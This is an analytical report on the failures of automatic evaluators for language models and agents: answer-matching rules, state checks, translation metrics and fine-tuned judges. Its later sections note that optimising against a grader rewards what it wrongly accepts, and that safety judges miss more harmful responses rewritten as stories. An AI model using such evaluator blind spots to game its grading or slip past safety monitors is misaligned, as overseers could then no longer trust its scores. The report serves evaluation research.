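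Other work suggests that rejections of this kind are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers used to train language models and concluded that answer-matching rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers. One of those studies, *TinyV* (2025), found that 38.5% of some 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The most common cause was a difference in wording when the reference answer or the response included ordinary words.

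### Web agents

The WebArena benchmark tests web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser, on self-hosted copies of shopping, forum and other sites. Its rules compare the agent's answer with a string, check the final web address, or inspect the resulting page. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by four agents on WebArena and four similar benchmarks. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the successes recorded under the official rules, but only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful passed those rules. In one of the missed runs, the agent was asked to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence and failed because the rule required the name alone.

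These errors affected some agents more than others. On WebArena, the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%, while the rules reversed their order, giving them 25.6% and 29.5%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 78 tasks, in which case the rules counted 20 successes for GPT-4o and 23 for Qwen2.5-VL, a gap that could easily be chance. The size of the undercount is harder to attribute to chance, because the experts and the rules scored the same runs. The rules counted a net 13 fewer successes than the experts did for GPT-4o and three fewer for Qwen2.5-VL.

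The expert labels may be too generous. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that another expert re-examined 30 of the best-looking runs labelled successful and judged eight to be failures. If that is typical, the rules missed fewer real successes than the 55.9% suggests. The sample is too small, and relies too much on one person's opinion, to provide a corrected figure.

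More recent audits still find correct work that the rules reject, though at lower rates. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of a smaller version of WebArena under four set-ups. Human reviewers checked every recorded failure and found that 9 to 14 per set-up were successes, which raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The usual causes were strict answer formats, completed changes that the final rule missed, and agents that reached a valid result but then stopped in a way the evaluator did not accept.

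Such errors can mislead a developer. In one comparison from their results, the agent passed 49 tasks under the official rules with a memory aid and a limit of 15 actions. With 25 actions it passed only 43, which suggests that the extra actions did harm. Human review raised the totals to 58 and 57, so nearly all of the apparent loss came from the scoring.

State checks avoid problems with wording, but they can depend on a particular route or location. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) examined the test scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. It found no wrong acceptances, but two annotators identified 37 and 35 wrong rejections. In one, the agent added the required spreadsheet column at D, but the script checked only column C. In another, the agent completed the task with shell commands instead of the graphical interface.

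Some state checks do much better than others. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. The evaluator had wrongly rejected a valid outcome in 5 of 23 cases from WebArena, 8 of 57 from OSWorld, and none of 24 from WorkArena, which checks particular records and fields in a business application. (These are shares of recorded failures, so they can't be compared directly with the recall figures from Lù and colleagues, which are shares of successes.) With only 24 cases, WorkArena's true rate could still be as high as about 12%, but a check plausibly works better when the task specifies which record should change.

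A state check can also be too lenient. τ-bench tests customer-service agents partly by comparing the final database with the expected one. In some tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket, and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. The rule is the same for both sets, but a larger share of the airline tasks call for no change.

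### The case for rules

Replacing the rules with a judge can give a more accurate overall success rate but let through more failed runs. On the runs from AgentRewardBench, *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that a GPT-4o judge's success rates differed from the human rates by 5.9 points on average, compared with 9.8 points for the official rules. But a judge's overall rate can be close to the human rate because the failed runs it passes and the successful runs it rejects cancel out. None of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one passed were failures. The rules are therefore better for a developer collecting successful runs as training data, because they let in fewer failed runs, although they also discard many successful ones.

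Rules are also reproducible, and persuasive wording cannot change how a string comparison works. Language-model judges are less dependable. When Huang and colleagues submitted meaningless symbols as answers to mathematical questions, one small model accepted 44.4% of them. For this reason, Wahi rejects any prompt edit that fails a fixed check, even if a language model approves it.

Perhaps the best argument for rules is that people can find their faults by reading them. The tolerance that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 is a single number in the code, and anyone who sees it can work out where it will fail without running a test. A judge's weights can't be read this way to find which answers it will get wrong. But rules only have this advantage if someone reads them. The fallback that entered a 3 for missing ratings was also plain in the code, but nobody had thought of that code as part of the metric.

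Answer-matching rules are usually right when they accept an answer, so a pipeline can keep those acceptances and send only the rejected answers to a model. Huang and colleagues tried this with the Hugging Face checker and a small model trained to verify answers. On Skywork-OR1, the share of correct answers recognised rose from 87.7% to 97.6%, while precision fell from 98.8% to 98.0%. The combined pipeline still has the model's weaknesses on every answer the rule rejects, including any nonsense the model can be tricked into accepting.

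### Repairs that carry over to other data

Wahi's test for prompt rules is whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case. The same test works for repairs to scoring code. Symbolic equivalence passes because a program that uses algebra to establish that 3/4 and 0.75 are equal is correct in any dataset, unless the question asks for a particular form. However, the program must first parse both expressions, and it can misparse either one. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing the reference answer can alter it, and that Math-Verify may mishandle problems with several answers.

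General text clean-up rules also don't depend on one dataset's format. *TimeWarp* (2026), a web-agent benchmark, ignores differences in case, spacing, accents and typographic quotation marks, and treats "thirteen" as a number. It also matches only whole words, so it doesn't find "10" in "100".

A more thorough repair is to test the property that makes an answer correct instead of comparing the answer with a stored one. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) does this for mathematics, using a separate program for each theorem to check whether a proposed object is a counterexample. One author reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions and agreed with 173. In one of the four disagreements, the model had correctly answered that no counterexample existed, but the program rejected the answer because it was written to take a counterexample as input. In *ComBench* (2026),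 a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, human reviewers assess whether each checker covers a whole class of valid objects or only the stored reference.

Such checks are harder to write when two correct outputs look very different as data. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) audited 200 decisions by its own checkers, and all six wrong rejections involved a correct surface that the system had divided into a different mesh of small pieces. Algebra would not have prevented these errors; the checker would need to compare the surfaces themselves.

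Logging a parse failure as missing data, instead of as a 3 or a wrong answer, also works on other datasets, because it makes no assumption about what the missing score would have been. Xin reports a checker's coverage, the share of inputs on which it returns any verdict, separately from its accuracy. The configuration with the faulty tolerance had returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the equivalent rewrites, but all of those verdicts were correct. Counting its crashes as rejections would have made a parser fault look like a fault in how it judges equivalence.

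Dropping the missing cases can introduce a different bias. That configuration returned no verdict on any answer written as a set, so a system that often answers with sets would be scored on an unrepresentative subset of its answers. It is safer to report the range. If 70 of 100 answers pass, 18 fail and 12 can't be parsed, the true pass rate by that rule is between 70% and 82%. But if the task explicitly requires a format and the system ignores it, the failure is the system's and should count against it.

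Other repairs work for only one dataset, such as a pattern that strips the words "The closest national park to Portland is" or a second branch that also looks in column D. These can be worth making on a fixed benchmark because they correct real errors there. But they don't help the checker handle a new phrasing or a different column, so a falling error rate on the repaired cases is not evidence that the checker has become more general.

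Even a carefully revised evaluator can assume that agents complete a task in a particular way. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, replaced substring matching with comparisons suited to each type of answer, and checked the site's stored state for tasks that change it. For some tasks, its evaluator looks for the network request that a browser sends when an agent submits a form. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that can create the requested forum post without sending that request. The evaluator does not count this as a success, so the paper went back to WebArena's older outcome checks for tasks of this kind.

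## How trained metrics and judges fare on new domains, questions and models

Trained metrics and fine-tuned judges can depend on one dataset just as closely as fixed rules do. They start from a general language model that has already learned about language from large amounts of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights on a smaller set of examples with known answers. COMET, a widely used metric for machine translation, is typical. It turns the source sentence, the translation and a human reference translation into three lists of numbers, and a small added network converts these into a quality score. Training changes the weights to reduce the average squared error on n rated translations:

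L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ (f_θ(x_i) − y_i)²

Here x_i is a translation with its source and reference, y_i is its human score, and f_θ(x_i) is the metric's score with weights θ.

This loss depends only on the n examples. If they all involve scoring a single answer, training can damage the model's ability to compare two answers, or to follow an unfamiliar instruction, without increasing the loss. A held-out set from the same source won't reveal the damage either.

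Lower agreement on new data does not prove that tuning made the model forget something. The new data may be harder for any evaluator, or the tuning examples may have taught the model little about that kind of data. More varied ratings would help in the second case, but they would not make difficult data easier to evaluate.

### Translation metrics on biomedical text

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly shared task that compares translation metrics with human ratings. In 2022 its organisers concluded that fine-tuned metrics were better than the older word-matching ones and "robust to different domains". The test covered news, e-commerce, social media and conversation. But metrics like COMET are trained mainly on ratings from earlier WMT tasks, and WMT often reuses the same domains each year.

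Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested fine-tuned metrics on translated abstracts of biomedical papers. The translations covered 11 language pairs and came from 21 participants in an earlier WMT task. Professional translators wrote new references because the original ones might have been poor or machine-made. Linguists with medical experience then marked the errors in each translation and their severity, producing about 25,000 rated segments.

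A metric's correlation with human ratings on this set can't be compared directly with its correlation on WMT data, because one set may be easier to rate. In the biomedical set, 72% of segments had no errors, against 45% in the WMT data. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured how far each metric outperformed three surface metrics (BLEU, chrF and TER), which count matching or edited words and characters and aren't trained on ratings. The table shows their average results for each type of metric, using Kendall's τ across individual segments.

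| Type of metric | WMT | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| Surface metrics | 0.142 | 0.168 |
| Pre-trained model that never learned from ratings (BERTScore and two versions of Prism) | 0.184 | 0.245 |
| Prompted GPT model (two versions of GEMBA) | 0.251 | 0.166 |
| Fine-tuned on ratings (seven metrics, including COMET) | 0.286 | 0.220 |

The fine-tuned metrics' lead over the surface metrics shrank from 0.145 to 0.051, while the lead of the pre-trained metrics not fine-tuned on ratings grew from 0.043 to 0.077. Even so, a version of COMET was the best single metric on the biomedical text, at 0.284. These results therefore support the advice to use COMET more strongly than the claim that it is robust.

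To find the source of the weakness, Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET on three language pairs and measured it at each stage. Its biomedical score was only 0.071 before any training on ratings. The score rose to 0.282 after one pass over WMT's overall quality ratings and was 0.270 after eight further passes over WMT's detailed error ratings. This is evidence against fine-tuning having erased biomedical ability, which should have made the score start high and fall. The score on WMT text also barely changed over those eight passes, from 0.324 to 0.323. COMET learned a good deal about judging biomedical translations from WMT ratings, but it scored lower on them than on WMT text at every stage.

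Adding just 1,000 biomedical ratings to COMET's training data raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. Training the underlying language model on more medical text improved BERTScore, which uses the same model, but not COMET, which lacked examples of how people rate medical translations. Such ratings are expensive, and Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026) argues in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* that metrics that work without a reference translation are especially vulnerable to a change of domain because they depend on so little labelled data.

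The size of the loss is less certain than its direction because it depends on which surface metric is the baseline. Zouhar and colleagues assume that surface metrics work equally well in every domain, but BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 on WMT text to 0.213 on biomedical text, while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. As a result, the fine-tuned metrics' lead over BLEU shrinks from 0.152 to 0.007, but their lead over TER shrinks only from 0.146 to 0.120.

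The prompted GPT metrics lost more on biomedical text than the fine-tuned ones, which is also hard to reconcile with the argument that fine-tuning causes the drop. GPT's undisclosed training data may have included WMT material, but biomedical text may also be difficult for strong metrics for some other reason. The gain from 1,000 ratings is better evidence that training data matters, because it comes from comparing versions of the same metric on the same test.

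### The shared tasks of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the WMT organisers reported that trained metrics do worse in unseen domains. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covered 16 language pairs, with source texts chosen to be difficult and segments about a paragraph long. The results below are averages over the 14 pairs with references. The segment score measures how often a metric orders two translations of the same text as the human ratings do, with an allowance for ties. The system score measures how well the metric reproduces the human comparisons between whole translation systems, including how clear each difference is.

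| Metric | How it works | System score | Segment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Pre-trained model, no ratings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Fine-tuned on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | Fine-tuned on ratings | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Fine-tuned, compares translation with source only | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-cand | Fine-tuned control, reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
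| GPT-4.1 | Prompted general model | 0.849 | 0.489 |

Metrics not trained on ratings ranked highest at scoring individual segments, though by small margins, while prompted general-purpose models were best at scoring whole systems. On these texts, COMETKiwi-22 did worse than a control metric that uses neither the source nor the reference and so cannot check whether a translation is accurate.

The texts were longer and harder, there were fewer of them per language, and the languages were more varied, so this may not simply be the biomedical result on a larger scale. Lavie and colleagues call the success of the untrained metrics surprising and say it needs more analysis.

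They tested one possible cause. Some of the translation systems had used automatic metrics as training targets, which can inflate the scores those metrics give them. When they kept only the systems unlikely to have done this, COMET-22's system score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while YiSi-1's barely changed (0.791 to 0.789). About three quarters of the gap between the two metrics therefore came from the choice of systems, not the domain of the text. They checked only system scores, so the segment results remain unexplained.

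The untrained metrics have a different weakness because they rely on the reference. YiSi-1's system score was 0.163 lower for language pairs with poor references than for those with good ones, while COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower.

Several kinds of metric also did poorly on a failure that was new to the 2025 task. Some systems translated into the wrong language or script, such as writing Serbian in Latin letters instead of the required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric identified disastrous translations using F1, which combines precision and recall. For Serbian, a second human annotator scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and COMET-22 42%. But chrF, which isn't trained on ratings, scored only 17%, so fine-tuning on older ratings can't fully explain the low scores.

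WMT (2026) expanded the task to 21 language pairs, 11 of them new, including English to Ligurian and English to Northern Sámi. It also changed the references, which are now corrected machine translations or synthetically generated. This could greatly affect reference-based metrics like YiSi-1. The title of the results paper, as cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), gives the main finding that compact open models are competitive quality evaluators. Such models can be prompted or fine-tuned, so this finding does not establish how well learned ratings carry over to new domains.

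### Judges outside their training format

A translation metric only has to return a number, but designers expect a judge to grade one answer, compare two, or apply a new criterion when the prompt asks for it. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, ran four fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets to check whether they keep this flexibility. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers (pairwise), Prometheus to grade a single answer (pointwise), and Auto-J to do both. None were trained on multi-turn conversations, which the MT-Bench column covers.

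| Evaluator | JudgeLM test, pairwise (accuracy) | PandaLM test, pairwise (accuracy) | Auto-J test, pairwise (agreement) | Prometheus test, pointwise (correlation) | MT-Bench, multi-turn (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM, 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J, 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus, 13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 | 53.2% |
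| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 | 66.9% |

The test sets differ in difficulty, so the gap to GPT-4 is more informative than the raw scores. JudgeLM is 1.8 points behind GPT-4 on its own test, 7.6 behind on PandaLM's and 11.6 behind on Auto-J's. GPT-4 supplied the labels for JudgeLM's test, which inflates GPT-4's score there. All four judges are at least 11 points behind on the multi-turn conversations. Auto-J, the only judge trained in both formats, transfers best across the pairwise tests and even beats PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

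Prometheus has the most extreme results. On its own test it matches the labels better than GPT-4 does, but it gets only 24.6% right when asked to choose between two answers from JudgeLM's test. Much of that failure comes from the format, because Prometheus could no longer give its answer in the form the prompt requested. When Huang, Qu and colleagues instead had it grade each answer separately and then compared the two grades, its accuracy rose to 54.2%.

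Other instructions had little effect too. Auto-J was 58.3% accurate on one set of questions when prompted to look specifically for factual errors, and 59.6% accurate with its standard prompt. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to the output format they had learned even when prompted to reason before giving a verdict. Wahi's most successful change to a judge, putting the reasoning before the verdict, would therefore have no effect on these two.

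A fine-tuned judge can still benefit from a tailored prompt, which raised Auto-J's accuracy on one safety test from 71.8% to 86.9%. When a prompt lowers a judge's accuracy, that does not necessarily mean fine-tuning damaged the judge. Adding worked examples cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%, but it also cut GPT-4's from 75.8% to 64.9%.

Huang, Qu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a judge into a classifier for one task. As evidence, they trained three kinds of evaluator on each judge's data: a 7B language model that wrote its verdict as text, the same model with a simple scoring layer in place of its text output, and DeBERTa, a text classifier about 20 times smaller. On JudgeLM's test, they scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% respectively. Their individual verdicts matched one another much more closely than they matched GPT-4's.

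If a small classifier does as well as a large language model on a test, the test doesn't require the large model's general abilities, and a high score is no evidence that a judge still has them. Accuracy on the judges' own test sets therefore could not have revealed the failures in the table. The small classifier, DeBERTa, did fall well behind on Auto-J's test, probably because it can read only 512 tokens.

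A fine-tuned judge's confidence can help identify which of its verdicts are unreliable. Huang, Qu and colleagues measured each judge's confidence in the words of its verdict, subtracted the same measure for its base model, and sent the half of the items with the lower scores to GPT-4. JudgeLM's average over four tests rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%. Sending a random half would be expected to give about 74.3%, so selecting items by confidence accounts for roughly three points of the improvement.

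The study can't establish how much ability the judges lost through fine-tuning. It compares judges of 7 or 13 billion parameters, built on open models from 2023, with a far more capable model, and never tests the base models they were tuned from. Models that small might have done badly in an unfamiliar format anyway.

### Judging the outputs of newer models

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, include the missing comparison. They study judges that choose the better of two responses, and they treat the input as coming from two sources that can change separately:

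X = Q × R × R

Q is the distribution of questions and R the distribution of responses. A new exam changes Q, and a newly released model changes R.

Most of Singh and colleagues' results use DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Their "weak" responses come from four older or smaller models that solved 17% to 26% of these problems at the first attempt, and their "strong" responses come from five newer or larger models that solved 42% to 50%. Each item pairs a correct and an incorrect response by the same model to the same question, so a judge can't succeed by recognising a better model's style. The weak and strong sets use the same questions, and no judge evaluates responses from its own base model.

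They fine-tuned three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, with three recipes:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to reproduce explanations by GPT-4o that reached the right verdict.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour explanations that reached the right verdict over explanations that reached the wrong one.
- The third recipe trains on both objectives together.

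A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the correct response when the two are shown in either order. A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%. The table gives this accuracy, in per cent, on questions that were not in the training data.

| Base model and recipe | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak |
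|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 | 42.6 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 | 57.2 |
| Ministral-8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 45.9 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
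| Mistral-24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 68.5 |

All nine judges trained on weak models' responses did worse on strong models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The drop doesn't measure only how quickly a judge goes out of date, because the newer responses are also harder to judge. A strong model's wrong answer is presumably more convincing than a weak model's.

The base models show how much the second effect matters. They had no judge training to become outdated, yet they lost 2.7 to 4.7 points between weak and strong responses. In four of the nine cases, the fine-tuned judge lost less than its base model. The comparison is imperfect because the base models score only 28% to 41% and so have less room to fall. Wrong labels may also contribute to the losses. Singh and colleagues decide whether a response is correct by matching it against a stored answer, and such matching can reject correct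 answers more often when stronger models write them.

Retraining gives a cleaner comparison because the second and third columns of figures differ only in the source of the training responses. The test pairs, base model and training recipe are the same, so harder test items can't explain a difference between the columns. Training on strong responses helped in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. With 2,500 test pairs, the smallest gains could be due to chance, but most are too large.

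Part of the benefit of training judges on strong responses comes from matching the training data to the models being judged. If strong responses were simply better training material, judges trained on them should also do better on weak responses, but in six of the nine cases they did worse, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. For Mistral-24B with both objectives, switching to strong training responses gained 5.9 points on strong responses and lost 2.9 on weak ones. Ministral-8B with the same recipe, however, improved on both.

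The largest judge does not seem to gain the most from new data under DPO, although Singh and colleagues say it does. They report a gain of 7.6 points for that judge, Mistral-24B, but the gain calculated from the accuracies is 4.4 points. That is almost the same as Ministral-8B's gain (4.3) and less than Llama-3.1-8B's (7.0).

Old training data still helped. On strong responses, every judge trained on weak ones beat its own untuned base model, by 6 to 28 points. Mistral-24B rose from 38.0% to 65.2% with old data and both objectives, and new data added another 5.9 points. A team with labels only for last year's models would do better to tune on those than not to tune at all, at least for judging mathematics.

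Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two of the base models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields that depend more on knowledge. The drop from weak to strong responses was only 0.1 to 1.8 points, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. A judge can therefore go out of date faster on some subjects than on others. All the responses come from open models released between June 2024 and March 2025, so neither experiment covers a larger jump in ability.

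### Questions the judge has seen before

In the other half of the experiment, Singh and colleagues kept the source of the responses fixed and changed the questions. They tested each judge on new responses to questions from its training data, and then on responses to questions it had never seen. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Mistral-24B trained on strong responses with both objectives had the largest drop, 10.2 points, from 81.3% to 71.1%. Only Ministral-8B with SFT improved, by 0.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, every judge lost accuracy, by 1.1 to 4.5 points.

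The untuned models' accuracy on the two sets of DeepScaleR questions differed by at most 1.7 points, so the unseen questions were hardly any harder, and difficulty was not the main reason the tuned judges did worse on them. The judges had learned something about particular questions that helped them judge new responses to those questions. The simplest explanation is that they had memorized the correct answers, which would make it easy to tell which response is right without following the reasoning in either, though the experiment does not test this directly.

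This affects how designers should split their labelled data. Suppose a dataset has ten responses to each of 200 questions, and a designer puts a random fifth of the responses in the held-out set. Nearly every held-out question will then also appear in the tuning set. Held-out accuracy will look good partly because the judge was tuned on the same questions, and it will lose this advantage on new ones. The designer can avoid this problem by splitting the data by question, so that all ten responses to a question go in the same set.

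### Continuing to train an old judge

Retraining a judge from scratch each time a new model appears takes a lot of compute. Singh and colleagues tried to reduce this by taking a DPO judge trained for three passes on weak responses and giving it one more pass on strong responses.

| Base model | Tested on | Weak only | Weak, then strong | Strong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong responses | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
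| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak responses | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| Ministral-8B | Strong responses | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Ministral-8B | Weak responses | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral-24B | Strong responses | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-24B | Weak responses | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 |

Singh and colleagues call this a more balanced way to adapt, but the accuracies don't support their claim that the advantage of retraining from scratch largely disappears. On strong responses, the judges trained only on strong data are still 3.7 to 4.3 points ahead. The extra pass improved Llama-3.1-8B by 3.3 points but made almost no difference to the other two. It also used only about 1,000 training steps on new data, against 2,800 for the judges trained from scratch, so a longer pass might have closed more of the gap.

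The outcome also depended on a setting that controls how far DPO lets a judge move from its starting point. The table shows results for the tighter of the two values tested. With the looser one, Mistral-24B scored 62.4% on strong responses after the extra pass, three points below its starting score.

Accuracy drops less from weak to strong responses for the continued judges than for the original ones, which is one of the measures behind the claim of balance. For Ministral-8B the drop shrank from 1.6 points to 0.4, but only because the judge became less accurate on weak responses. Its accuracy on strong responses did not improve.

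## What happens when outputs change style or are selected to score well

A judge can lose accuracy even if the questions and the underlying model stay the same, because its inputs also depend on how people prompt, filter and train the model. Three kinds of change have different effects:

- Style changes when the same content arrives in another form, such as a story instead of a list.
- Selection happens when someone generates many outputs and keeps those the evaluator scores highest.
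- Optimisation happens when someone alters the system, through its prompt or its training, until the evaluator scores it higher.

Selecting high-scoring outputs does not change the evaluator's error rate on each output, but it concentrates the errors in the outputs that people keep. Optimising a system to score well can raise the error rate, because the system learns to produce more of whatever the evaluator wrongly accepts. Labels collected on ordinary outputs, before any selection or optimisation, do not reflect either effect.

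### The same answer in another style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety judges, which are models fine-tuned to decide whether a response is harmful. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. A person then labelled the rewritten responses, and the new labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. The table gives each judge's false-negative rate, which is the share of harmful responses it labelled safe. The HarmBench judge is the classifier released with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

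| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA Guard | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The HarmBench judge missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories, a rise of 0.24 in its miss rate that is too large to attribute to chance. WildGuard's misses rose from one to six, which chance might explain. Bulleted lists made all four judges more accurate, but only by one or two responses in 100.

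Accuracy alone would have hidden some of this, because WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% on stories. It missed more harmful stories but also raised fewer false alarms on safe ones. The HarmBench judge and ShieldGemma changed in the same way, as if stories were less harmful in general, so a lower threshold for stories might catch some of the harmful ones they missed. It wouldn't fix everything, since the HarmBench judge's accuracy dropped from 83% to 75%. LLaMA Guard raised more false alarms on stories, so one correction for style would not suit every judge.

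Differences like these can distort a comparison between models. Suppose 30% of the responses from each of two models are harmful, but one model writes lists and the other writes stories. With the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured, the HarmBench judge would flag 37% of the lists and 29% of the stories, so the storytelling model would look safer even though both produce harmful responses at the same rate.

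The evidence comes from 100 responses and one rewriting model. A yes-or-no label also can't show whether a rewrite made a response milder without making it safe, so a few of the extra misses may reflect real softening. Eiras and colleagues add that some of the judges may have been trained on data similar to the original responses, which would inflate their starting scores.

### Picking the best of many outputs

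Suppose a system always answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and always gets the other 40 wrong. A judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. With one answer per question, the judge accepts 64 answers, of which 4 are wrong. Now let the system produce several answers to each question and keep one that the judge accepts, if there is one. The chance that at least one of n wrong answers gets through is

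1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the judge's false-positive rate. With 16 answers per question and f = 0.1, this comes to 81%.

| Answers per question | Questions with an accepted answer | Of these, wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 4 | 6% |
| 4 | 74 | 14 | 19% |
| 16 | 93 | 33 | 35% |

The system still answers 60 questions correctly, and the judge still accepts one in ten wrong answers. The measured pass rate has risen from 64% to 93% because more attempts give the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer.

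The formula assumes that the judge's verdicts on different answers are independent. If the system repeats the same mistake 16 times, the judge will probably treat most of the copies alike, and the extra attempts will raise the pass rate less. Real systems also get some questions right on one attempt and wrong on another, so selection can find correct answers that a single attempt would have missed. True accuracy may therefore rise too, though usually by less than the pass rate.

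In one experiment, selecting programs by a judge's score hardly raised the share that were correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judge them without access to the unit tests that determined whether a program was correct. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true rate. When the judge picked the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A judge from the same family with 8 billion parameters still left a gap of 38 points.

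Overall agreement with people is a poor guide to how well a judge will pick the best response. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all the responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But choosing the response it scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have achieved. GPT-5 gave the best of the four responses the top score 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

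Some prompts get good responses from every model, and others get poor ones from every model. If a judge can tell these prompts apart, its scores will correlate well with the reference scores across the dataset, even if it can't rank the four responses to any one prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in about two thirds of pairs.

Asking for a direct comparison on 7,000 pairs cut the share of ties from 60% to 4% and raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. The 61% probably overstates what direct comparison would achieve with four serious candidates, because each choice was between only two responses and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful one.

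*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, similarly found that judges were less accurate at picking a verified run from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than when there was only one alternative. Some of that drop is expected because more alternatives give a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that gets each comparison right 90% of the time, independently, would rank the verified run above all of four alternatives only 66% of the time.

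### Judging whether an attack succeeded

Safety researchers attack models with adversarial prompts to test whether they will comply with harmful requests. They commonly count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of the model's responses, and some attacks involve thousands of attempts. By the formula above, a model that never complied would still appear to fail on 81% of requests if each got 16 attempts and the judge had a 10% false-positive rate.

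*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked flagged responses against 6,642 human labels. The study used 100 harmful requests, four open models and five methods, from asking directly to automated searches over many versions of a prompt. People rated how willing the model was to comply, from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), not whether its instructions would work. A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The study compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench judge.

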